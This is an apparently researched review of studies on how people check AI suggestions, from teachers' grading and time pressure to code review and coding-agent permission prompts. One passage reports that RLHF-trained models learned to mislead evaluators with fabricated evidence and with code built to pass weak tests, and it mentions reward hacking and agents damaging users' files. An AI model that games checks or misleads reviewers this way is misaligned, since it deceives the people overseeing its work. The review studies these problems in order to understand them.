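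The suggested mark was always wrong. A list beside the work showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could check the mark by counting the correct answers and doubling the total. The suggestion was too harsh for teachers who saw work with four correct answers, where the fair mark was 8, and too lenient for those who saw work with only one, where the fair mark was 2. Teachers had to enter a mark themselves whether or not they agreed with the suggestion, so agreeing with the AI saved them no more work than agreeing with a colleague.

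Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one, which they call the grading fairness gap. When the suggested mark was too harsh, the average gap was 1.38 points if the suggestion was labeled as a colleague's and 1.58 if it was labeled as an AI's. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, including how leniently they had marked an earlier exercise, they estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). That is 22 percent of the gap with the colleague label, and press coverage has repeated this percentage. The unadjusted difference between the averages is 0.20 points, or about 14 percent.

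A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have had a gap of three points. Judging by the average gap, teachers left nearly half of the error in place when they thought a colleague had made it, and slightly more than half when they thought an AI had. The AI label made a real but modest difference, and most of the problem was there without it. Some of the gap may not come from the suggestion, since no group graded the work without one.

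When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The average gap was 1.93 points for a colleague's mark and 1.81 for an AI's, but the confidence interval for the difference (−0.63 to 0.41) is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. When Goulas and colleagues analysed all the teachers together, however, the effect of the AI label differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks, a pattern that a general tendency to trust machines would not produce.

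### What the teachers said about trust

After grading, the teachers rated whoever had suggested the mark on ability, fairness, good intentions, responsibility and whether they understood the reasons for the mark. On average they rated the AI lower than the colleague, and the difference was largest when the mark was lenient. They were slightly unwilling to let AI grade their students (an average of −1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5), although 48 percent used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons. Most of those who explained their reservations had ethical worries, for instance that an AI could not know that a student had been ill.

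The teachers expressed some distrust of AI but followed its harsh marks more closely than a colleague's. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, she offers an explanation: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence."

The experiment's evidence is too muddled to establish that teachers take strictness for competence, though they may well do so. Goulas and colleagues estimate that perceived ability accounts for 73 percent of the AI label's effect on harsh marks. They report that teachers who thought the grader more able left more of the harsh mark in place, which fits that estimate, but also that teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI, even when the mark was harsh. If both findings are true, perceived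 ability should have made teachers follow the AI less than the human grader. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so the marks may have influenced the ratings.

### Effort and belief compared

The difference between the labels is still good evidence that teachers' beliefs about the source matter. Saved effort can't explain it, because both groups did the same work. The list contained everything a teacher needed to work out the fair mark, so the source should have made no difference. Giving extra weight to the AI's mark is therefore automation bias in the sense used here, at least for harsh marks. Skitka's students also had all the evidence but showed no overall preference for the computer, so the bias is evidently not universal. Goulas and colleagues also had no group that saw the mark without a label, so teachers may have been unusually ready to overrule a harsh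 colleague rather than unusually ready to follow an AI.

Beck and colleagues' finding about attitudes is more consistent with this than the teachers' complaints suggest. In their study, sceptical people caught more errors than others did, whereas Goulas and colleagues compared groups of teachers who were equally sceptical on average. The AI label clearly affected teachers who were confident with technology and had little or no effect on those who were not, although the differences between some groups are uncertain.

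The typing step is more limited evidence that people defer to AI to save effort. It shows that a few seconds of extra work can make people less willing to flag a figure, but not that they examine it less carefully, which is what deference involves. To test that, researchers would have to change how hard it is to find an error while keeping the work of correcting it the same. The differences in effort and belief that these experiments tested also don't account for most of the mistakes. People who only had to click still got about a third of the figures wrong, and teachers left much of a colleague's error uncorrected too.

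## Checking when suggestions are faster, more fluent and more often right

A newer AI tool is often faster, more polished and more accurate than the one it replaces, so anyone comparing the two sees all three changes at once. Under the extended decision rule, only greater accuracy is a good reason to check less, unless the polish also makes errors harder to find. People who check an answer less just because it is quick or polished are probably misjudging the AI's accuracy or not working out whether checking is worthwhile.

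### A fast answer and a hurried reviewer

How fast an AI answers is separate from how much time its user has. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) varied only the AI's speed. They gave 240 people three writing or advice tasks, such as inventing a slogan or improving an email to a friend, and made a chatbot wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds before it began each answer.

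The wait made no significant difference to how many prompts people sent or how often they copied and pasted the chatbot's text. But it did affect how thoughtful they found the answers, which they rated 5.76 on a seven-point scale after a two-second wait, 6.09 after nine seconds and 6.11 after twenty. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

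If quick answers seem less thoughtful, people might be slightly more suspicious of them. However, trust ratings did not differ significantly, and *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) found that people trusted and relied on a partner less the longer they had to wait for it. Tan and colleagues note that people tend to read a pause as deliberation when they expect a task to be complex, and as a fault when they expect speed, which may explain the difference. Tan and colleagues planted no errors, so their results don't show whether anyone checked less. Nobody seems to have varied the speed of an AI's answers, put mistakes in them and counted how many people noticed.

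The evidence about hurried reviewers is better. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi and colleagues trained 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class, and told them that an AI was 85 percent accurate. The participants then saw 36 new cases with the AI's predictions, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. The researchers had reversed the AI's correct prediction in eight cases where people should have known enough to disagree. Participants rejected 48 percent of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25.

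In the other 28 cases, people disagreed with about one prediction in ten, however long they had. Judging from the accuracy figures, about seven of those 28 predictions were also wrong, so extra time apparently helped only where people knew enough to recognise the error. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each person saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit. Participants also had to wait until the time ran out before moving on, so the longer limits both reduced the hurry and imposed a pause, which is a form of cognitive forcing.

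Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, used logic puzzles in which people prescribed medicines to sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a correct but inferior one 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one otherwise. In an experiment with 316 people, some saw timers that urged them to finish each puzzle within a minute. Among those who saw the AI's recommendation from the start, the results were:

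| | No timers | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per puzzle | 76 s | 41 s |
| Overreliance | 41% | 59% |
| Accuracy with AI | 77% | 74% |
| Accuracy of a separate group without AI | 66% | 51% |

Overreliance here includes accepting the inferior medicines. The hurried participants followed more bad recommendations, but the AI also seems to have limited the damage from hurrying, which was far greater for people without AI. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the same researchers turned the timers on and off every five minutes and found no significant rise in overreliance. People stayed fast after the timer disappeared, which would have hidden some of the effect and also suggests that a rushed period can leave people with quicker habits.

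Hurry does not always make people rely on AI more. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's answer. Giving them less time to revise their answers usually made them rely on the AI less. Perhaps hurried people tend to keep whichever answer they already have, whether it is the AI's or their own.

Time pressure had a smaller effect in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of pathology. Average agreement with the AI's advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The average includes both good and bad advice, so following the AI more closely may sometimes have been an improvement.

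Reviewers can still end up hurried if their employer raises quotas to match a fast AI. Someone who reviews 20 drafts an hour has three minutes for each, but at 100 drafts an hour they have 36 seconds. Checking one draft carefully then leaves too little time for the others. The quota causes this harm, so the employer could avoid it without slowing the AI down.

### Warm, confident and finished-looking answers

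Testing fluency alone would require showing people the same mistake in plain and in polished wording. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) ran a similar test in *The Decision to Verify*, but varied warmth instead of polish. They asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil, and showed a chatbot's answer with each. Three of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, the opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to explore the topic further. A browser extension recorded which other pages people opened.

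The chatbot's warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer (p = 0.03), but it made no significant difference to whether they consulted other sources. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large but narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057), so warmth may have made people more willing to agree in general without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. People were also not significantly less likely to pick the right option when the chatbot giving a wrong answer was warm. Some of those who rejected the neutral chatbot's wrong answer presumably chose another wrong one.

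How much people checked depended much more on their own habits than on the chatbot's style. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened none. Those who opened more of these pages were no more accurate, perhaps because Yazan and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions on which online sources conflict or mislead.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied a chatbot's warmth and how far it tailored its replies to the user. Warmth had no obvious effect. In every condition, between 38 and 44 percent of people changed their decision from approval to rejection after talking to the chatbot.

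The evidence on length and confident wording is more scattered. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. Those qualities often occur together, and longer answers take more effort to check. In the clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

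People might also check less when an AI's output looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), where "fluency" means people's skill at using AI, offers some evidence from real use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced something like a document, app or piece of code. Users in these conversations were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7 points) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (3.1 points). But they were more likely to clarify what they wanted (14.7 points), so they had not simply lost interest.

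The output's polish may have discouraged people from questioning it, but Anthropic gives other explanations that are just as good. Facts may matter less for a web page design than for a legal analysis. People may also have checked the output in ways Anthropic could not see, such as showing a document to a colleague or running the code, which is often a better check than asking the chatbot to explain it.

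### Models trained on human approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers adjust the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. If raters approve wrong answers that look right, this process can reward the model for producing such answers.

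Wen and colleagues tested whether that happens. They had 35 experienced readers judge answers to questions about a long passage, with three minutes for each, and ten computing students judge programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from a model before or after this training. They were paid more for correct judgements. These were their miss rates:

| Task | What the training rewarded | Before | After |
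|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted human ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted human preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). Reduced effort therefore does not explain why they missed more errors.

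On the questions, the trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. This resembles greater fluency, though the content changed as well as the style. The programs, by contrast, became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the evaluators had to rely on a few tests of their own, which many faulty programs passed. The same amount of checking therefore found fewer errors.

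The programming model also was not trained on human ratings. The researchers rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests because they had seen evaluators write tests like these. That result shows the danger of training a model against a weak check, whether or not a person does the checking. When the researchers rewarded models for correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

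The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so the miss rates are a poor guide to today's systems. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which cites Wen and colleagues, reports that training with debate makes models less prone to *reward hacking*, or earning a high score without doing the task well. The feedback in that training came from an AI, so the result does not show whether human reviewers would catch more mistakes.

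### Why people miss rare errors

People check a more accurate AI less, as the rule predicts. In an experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people caught more of an automated system's failures when it failed more often, although they always caught fewer than when they did the job manually. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people with more reliable aids still tend to be faster and more accurate overall. It also reports that people often underestimate how reliable an aid is, as Skitka's students did, so they may check less without trusting it blindly.

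Psychologists have studied rare errors most closely in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. When targets become rare, people miss a larger share of them, which is called the *prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets when a tenth of images or fewer contain one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that also found the effect in radiologists and airport screeners.

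This reasoning is partly sound. In the previous section's invented example, 60 percent of wrong figures and 20 percent of right ones look wrong to the reviewer. If half of all figures are wrong, one that looks wrong has a 75 percent chance of being wrong. If only 100 in 1,000 are wrong, 60 of those look wrong, but so do 180 of the 900 right ones, so a figure that looks wrong has only a 25 percent chance of being wrong. If a miss and a false correction do equal harm, the reviewer should now accept every figure, even though they can tell wrong figures from right ones as well as before. Flagging the figures that look wrong is worthwhile only if a miss does more than three times as much harm as a false correction.

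People's errors do shift in this direction. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses data from students who classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. As cancerous cells became rarer, students missed more of them but raised fewer false alarms. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) also analyses the effect as a shift in the criterion for flagging.

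But people also look less carefully. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) bases that conclusion on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets present in either 10 or 50 percent of displays. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduce the prevalence effect. Belief, failing attention and saved effort may therefore all contribute. Haste seems to matter less, because forcing people to respond more slowly did not help in the experiments in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

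It is less clear that better AI makes people's minds wander. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found no link between how reliable automation was and mind wandering, though it had only 16 participants. Reviewing suggestions also differs from searching images, because the reviewer can often compare an answer with a source. A direct test would give reviewers the same kind of AI suggestions with different error rates. This would take a lot of reviewing, because if the AI is right 99 percent of the time, a reviewer has to read 1,000 suggestions to see about ten errors.

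The miss rate can also rise when the reviewer has not changed. Suppose an AI makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and a reviewer catches 80 percent of the obvious errors and 30 percent of the subtle ones, roughly as people did in Beck and colleagues' study. The reviewer misses 16 obvious errors and 14 subtle ones, a miss rate of 30 percent. If a better AI makes only the 20 subtle errors, the reviewer still misses 14, but the miss rate is now 70 percent. A company that saw only the two miss rates might wrongly conclude that its staff had stopped paying attention.

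### How many errors get through

The number of errors that get through is the number of suggestions, multiplied by the AI's error rate and the reviewer's miss rate. With 1,000 suggestions and invented miss rates, a large improvement in the AI might have this effect:

| AI accuracy | Errors made | Miss rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| 99% | 10 | 80% | 8 |

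The reviewer now misses 80% of the errors, up from 40%, but the final work has only eight errors per 1,000 suggestions, down from 40. Without any review, it would have ten. The review is now hardly worth the effort, because it catches only two errors per 1,000 suggestions, down from 60. If the reviewer also introduces an error into just one in 400 correct suggestions, the review does slightly more harm than good.

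A smaller improvement might not make up for the decline in checking, as in the example in the first section. The benefit can also disappear if people use the better AI more. If it makes 5,000 suggestions, 99 percent of them correct, and people miss 80 percent of the errors, 40 errors again go uncaught.

The total number of errors that get through can also fall while the number of severe ones rises. Suppose that ten of the original 100 errors are severe, and that the reviewer misses 40 percent of both kinds. Four severe errors and 36 minor ones get through. If the new AI makes no minor errors but still makes all ten severe ones, an 80 percent miss rate lets eight severe errors through. The outcome is worse than before if a severe error does more than nine times as much harm as a minor one, as it easily could if the minor errors are misspelled names and the severe ones are wrong drug doses.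 The rise in severe errors is due entirely to the reviewer becoming less careful, because at a 40 percent miss rate four would still have got through.

If an AI gives the same wrong advice to thousands of people, it can harm them all at once. But when more people see an error, it is also more likely that someone will notice it. If ten reviewers see the same error and each independently has an 80 percent chance of missing it, the chance that all ten miss it is only about 11 percent. This protects the others only if a reviewer can recognize the error from a single case and then warn them.

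AI suggestions are sometimes unreliable. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge how well the model worked across all patients.

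Adding reviewers may not help if they tend to miss the same things. Epping and colleagues combined the students' judgements of blood cells by majority vote, seven at a time. This usually reduced errors, but when only 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, it made misses more common. The average student missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous cells in that condition, so the majority was often wrong. If each reviewer independently has the same probability p of catching an error, a majority of three catches it with probability

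p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. With the 80 percent miss rate from the example above, a majority of three would miss about 90 percent of errors. A rule that sent a suggestion back whenever any one of the three objected would miss only 51 percent, but it would also send back more suggestions that were right.

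## Code suggestions and the review of AI-written code

A wrong line of code usually has to get past several checks before it goes into use. The programmer can read it, tests can fail, and a colleague can object. Many languages also have a compiler, which translates the code into a form the computer can run and rejects some faulty code. Because programmers can still find a mistake later, they have a reason to accept suggestions quickly that someone answering an email doesn't have. Whether this works depends on which later checks they carry out and which errors those checks can find.

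### Accepting a line and reviewing a change

An assistant such as GitHub Copilot predicts the code that comes next as the programmer types. The editor typically shows the prediction in grey after the cursor. Pressing Tab inserts it, and typing something else dismisses it. To check a suggestion, the programmer has to read it and compare it with what they were about to write, which they usually still have in mind. They may also have to look up an unfamiliar function.

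A coding agent takes on larger tasks. The programmer describes what they want, and the agent edits the files, runs the program and returns a finished change. The programmer sees this change as a *diff*, which marks the lines the agent added and removed. *VibeJam* (2026) describes a research platform where the programmer can press a button to accept or reject the changes in one file or the whole project. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, an agent's change often arrives as a *pull request*, a proposal that the project's maintainers can discuss, reject or *merge* into the main code.

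Checking a finished change takes more work, because the reviewer has to find out how the agent approached the task, trace the effects on code outside the diff, and notice anything missing. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, 55 percent found large changes or changes to several files difficult to review, and 51 percent found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. More than two-thirds agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. But only 7 percent said they reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI-written code in roughly the same way as other pull requests, and 57 percent said they paid more attention to whether such changes were needlessly large or complex.

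### What running the code reveals

Suppose that a shop charges 5 euros for delivery but delivers orders of 50 euros or more free. An assistant suggests this Python function:

```python
def delivery_charge(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The comparison should be `>=`, because an order of exactly 50 euros should be free. A programmer who accepts the function without reading it might then run two tests:

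```python
assert delivery_charge(80) == 0
assert delivery_charge(20) == 5
```

Both tests pass, though they would have caught several other mistakes. If the assistant had left out a colon, the file would not have run. If it had misspelled `total` in the comparison, the first test would have stopped with an error, and if it had written `<` instead of `>`, both tests would have failed. Running the code catches errors like these more quickly and reliably than reading it. But tests catch the wrong boundary only if one of them uses an order of exactly 50 euros. If the programmer asks the assistant to write that test too, it may repeat its mistake and write a test that expects a charge of 5, which will seem to confirm that the code is right.

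Accepting suggestions before reviewing them can still be sensible. Suppose that 20 of 100 suggestions are wrong and tests expose 14 of them. A programmer who runs the tests first can fix those 14 and then has only 86 suggestions left to read. Six of these are still wrong, but that is only about 7 percent, and their errors cause no visible failure. The programmer will probably miss a larger share of them, as with other rare and subtle errors, or may decide that reading the 86 is no longer worth the effort.

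When a test fails, people can often repair the code. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, studied 917 students who told an AI what program to write. If the AI's program was correct, the system planted a bug, such as a sorting loop that started in the wrong place, to make it fail the tests. Students were more likely to succeed on their next attempt after a planted bug than after an error caused by their own instructions. They knew that the AI was likely to make mistakes and could see that a test had failed, so the study doesn't show whether people notice errors they haven't been alerted to.

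### From early assistants to 2026

Early studies of code assistants gave reasons for concern. An eye-tracking study from 2022 found that programmers spent less time reading code when they used Copilot. Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. Mozannar and colleagues found that programmers sometimes accepted suggestions first and checked them later. But Kraishan (2026) notes in *Not All Agents Are Equal* that another user study partly contradicted Perry and colleagues.

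Many programmers now say they accept AI-written code before fully reviewing it. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, only 25 percent said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, a much smaller share than in METR's first trial. More of them (73 percent) said they ran the code and looked at the output, but only 27 percent used unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately. All but one had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, though those who read more carefully reported fewer such cases (a correlation of −0.53). The survey has no comparable figure for code written by people, and most experienced programmers have probably accepted a colleague's subtle bug too.

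*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), an eye-tracking experiment, found that people looked at code for longer when it was labelled as AI-generated. The researchers asked 32 software practitioners to review four Python files, all written by people. They labelled some sections as AI-generated and changed which sections had the label from one participant to another. The difference was largest for one 25-line section, where participants spent about 15 extra seconds, or 60 percent more time, when it had the label.

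Participants' eyes moved across labelled and unlabelled code in steps of about the same length, which Khojah and colleagues take as a sign that participants read both equally thoroughly. They may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt that had supposedly produced it, which appeared only in the label. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not measure how many of them participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. The task also differed from everyday work with Copilot, because participants only had to review code, while someone writing a program wants to keep writing.

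### Accepting code without understanding it

*From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (Welter, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), a study at Saarland University, compared an AI assistant with a human partner. The researchers randomly assigned 19 students to work either in pairs without AI (six pairs) or alone with Copilot (seven people). The students had 45 minutes to write missing functions for a password manager with about 400 lines of code. The pairs talked to each other, and the students with Copilot thought aloud.

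The researchers divided the recordings into episodes, each of which began when someone needed or shared some knowledge, and classified how each episode ended. Their measure of uncritical acceptance was the "trust" ending, in which the person accepted a contribution without fully understanding it, for example by saying "Fine with me". The share of episodes that ended this way was more than twice as large with Copilot as between human partners. But the human pairs had almost twice as many episodes per session (35 compared with 18), so the number of "trust" endings per session was probably not much higher with Copilot.

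Accepting code without understanding it differs somewhat from deference, because a programmer can accept a puzzling suggestion and then test it, or fully understand a suggestion and never check it. Welter and colleagues did not count how many of the accepted suggestions were wrong, so they report no miss rate.

The study had 13 sessions, so one or two unusually trusting people could have changed the result considerably. One researcher classified all the episodes, although four others checked a sample. People also don't say everything they think. This version of Copilot was hard to question, while a human partner could explain their reasoning. Nobody worked alone without AI, so some of the difference may come from having no partner to argue with.

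Sven Apel, whose group ran the study, attributes the result to "a certain degree of complacency" in Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025). The experiment did not test this explanation, and the paper also suggests the time limit, the lack of consequences for errors and the effort of checking as possible causes. Participants still read some of Copilot's suggestions. Most forgot the command that saves changes to a database, and when Copilot suggested it in one function, they realised that they needed it in others too.

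### How often researchers saw bias

In another small study, *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 developers, half of them students, work on their own projects for an hour each. They divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, 808 of which involved AI, such as writing a prompt or copying the AI's code. From what the developer did and said, they judged whether a cognitive bias lay behind each action, using 15 categories they had drawn up with a psychologist.

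The researchers linked 56 percent of the AI actions to at least one bias, compared with 44 percent of the other actions. (The abstract wrongly gives the first figure as the share of all biased actions that involved AI, which was 46 percent.)

The two most common categories among the AI actions often involved accepting suggestions. Zhou and colleagues labelled 156 actions "instant gratification", preferring a quick result even if it causes problems later. One developer copied styling code from ChatGPT without being sure it would work, and it broke his page. They labelled another 102 "suggester preference", a category that includes automation bias. One developer building a dashboard kept pasting in code without reading it until, after seven minutes, he had a version that ran without errors. Both categories also cover other actions, so the counts include more than unchecked acceptances. Some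 biases led developers to reject AI suggestions instead. One dismissed a correct answer from ChatGPT because an earlier one had been faulty.

The study's labels do not seem to have separated biased decisions from reasonable risks very well. Developers undid or redid 30 percent of the AI actions labelled as biased and 29 percent of the other AI actions. For "suggester preference", the share was only 22 percent. These figures cover only what developers reversed during the session, so they leave out bugs that surfaced later.

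### What people miss when the tests pass

An experiment with planted defects gives better evidence of what happens when people accept code and check it afterwards. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and passed them but contained a hidden defect in the other two. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

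In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. The researchers traced how far people got in each case:

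| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Checked for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

People did nothing beyond running the required tests in only six of the 43 failures. In most of the others, they made a further check that could not have revealed the defect or that they misunderstood. Some of the general checks were hardly independent, because people asked the agent to check its own code. After 34 of the 43 failures, people rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Passing the tests and doing a little extra checking had apparently reassured them more than it should have.

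People spent almost twice as long on tasks where they found the defect (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), so more effort might have helped, although some of that time must have gone on repairing it. Skill also mattered, with the seven advanced programmers fixing 57 percent of the hidden defects and the six beginners fixing 17 percent. After everyone had seen their results for the first three tasks, the share of defects fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. People were no more likely to make extra checks than before, but the checks they made revealed the defect more often.

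Seeing tests fail seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with failed tests, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so this needs a larger test. People fixed 75 percent of the billing errors but only 8 percent of the defects in another task, so the overall success rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

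### How people review agents' pull requests

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review on GitHub for 61 percent of 33,596 pull requests from coding agents. Most of these pull requests came from projects with no human pull requests in the data to compare them with. In projects that had both kinds, 29 percent of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35 percent of those from humans. People took part in reviewing almost the same share of each (30.1 percent of the agents' and 30.8 percent of the humans'). A maintainer who reads a change carefully and merges it without comment leaves no record of a review, so people may have read many more changes than these figures show.

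People reviewed the agents' changes differently from those written by humans. Among the reviewed pull requests in these projects, people were the only reviewers for 8 percent of those from agents and 25 percent of those from humans. AI tools reviewed the rest, with or without a person. About a quarter of people's comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix something, compared with less than 2 percent of their comments on human work. These instructions don't show that people checked less, because a person may have to read the code closely before giving one.

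Some findings suggest that people are harder on AI-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8 percent more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which maintainers merged fewer pull requests made with the agent Claude Code than human-written ones from the same authors and projects. But a rejection does not prove that the code was reviewed carefully, because maintainers also close pull requests that duplicate other work or that nobody has followed up.

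The time a pull request waits for review is an even less reliable sign of scrutiny, because it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading the change. Kraishan found that pull requests from Claude Code typically waited 12.6 hours for a first human review, while those from four other agents waited one to four hours. Claude Code's pull requests also had a median of 495 changed lines, compared with 61 to 96 for the others, and their size may have put reviewers off. Kraishan had no equivalent figures for human pull requests.

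Most of these studies draw on the same collection of pull requests, AIDev. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that studies of AIDev have reached opposite conclusions about how large AI changes are, how often maintainers accept them and how much effort they take to review, depending on which agents and projects the researchers included.

### Errors found after merging

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed merged changes by AI agents and humans for 30 days to see which needed fixing. An AI judge, which agreed well with human judges on a sample, classified whether a later change actually fixed an earlier one. By this measure, 3.68 percent of the agents' changes and 2.34 percent of the humans' changes were fixed. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for humans' (confidence interval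 1.10 to 2.39). About 70 percent of the fixes to agents' changes came in pull requests opened by the same agent.

Among AI agents' code changes in the same project that touched a similar number of files, those with ten times as many review comments and decisions had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. The time under review made no significant difference. Reviewers probably have more to discuss when a change is difficult, so the higher odds don't mean reviewing was useless.

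Kraishan's results are quite different for *reverts*, where someone undoes a change completely. He found that 6.1 percent of changes from OpenAI's agent Codex were reverted over 90 days, compared with 11.5 percent of human changes and 14.5 percent of changes from the agent Devin. The revert rates of three other agents did not differ significantly from the human rate. Yet in the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, Codex's changes needed fixes more often than those of any other agent.

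The two studies measured different things, and a change can need a small repair without needing to be undone. Kraishan's comparison is also weaker because many of the Codex changes came from projects that supplied no human changes, whereas Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents and humans within the same projects. In addition, Kraishan identified reverts from the messages attached to later edits of the same file, so some of those reverts may have undone other people's work. The evidence therefore suggests that agents' changes need fixing somewhat more often, but it does not support a general claim that AI-written code is more likely to fail.

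A higher rate of fixes does not show that reviewers are less careful with AI-written code, because agents may have made more errors while reviewers caught the same share as usual. To calculate the share of errors that reviewers miss, researchers would also need to know how many errors reviewers caught before merging and how many nobody has found yet. Both studies cover changes from December 2024 to July 2025, and the agents that programmers use now are much more capable.

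## Approving a coding agent's actions one prompt at a time

A coding agent may install software, read a file of passwords or delete a folder outside the project, and none of this appears in the diff. Many coding agents therefore ask for permission before they act. The proposed action is a suggestion, but unlike a bad line of code, a bad action often gets no later check, and a deleted folder may be impossible to recover.

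### What a prompt asks

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a typical prompt shows a description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can say yes, say yes and turn off prompts for similar commands, hand the decisions to an automated check, or say no. Most commands that only read or list files run without a prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the user says no without a comment, the agent's turn ends and the user has to write something to restart it. Refusing therefore takes more effort than approving, much as flagging a figure took more effort than accepting it when Beck and colleagues' participants had to type a correction.

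Permission prompts add up quickly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical session has about four user instructions, and that each sets off around ten actions, though not all of these need permission.

Some prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains, so the user has to open the script to check it. The paper analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt had contained too little information (some reports involved both).

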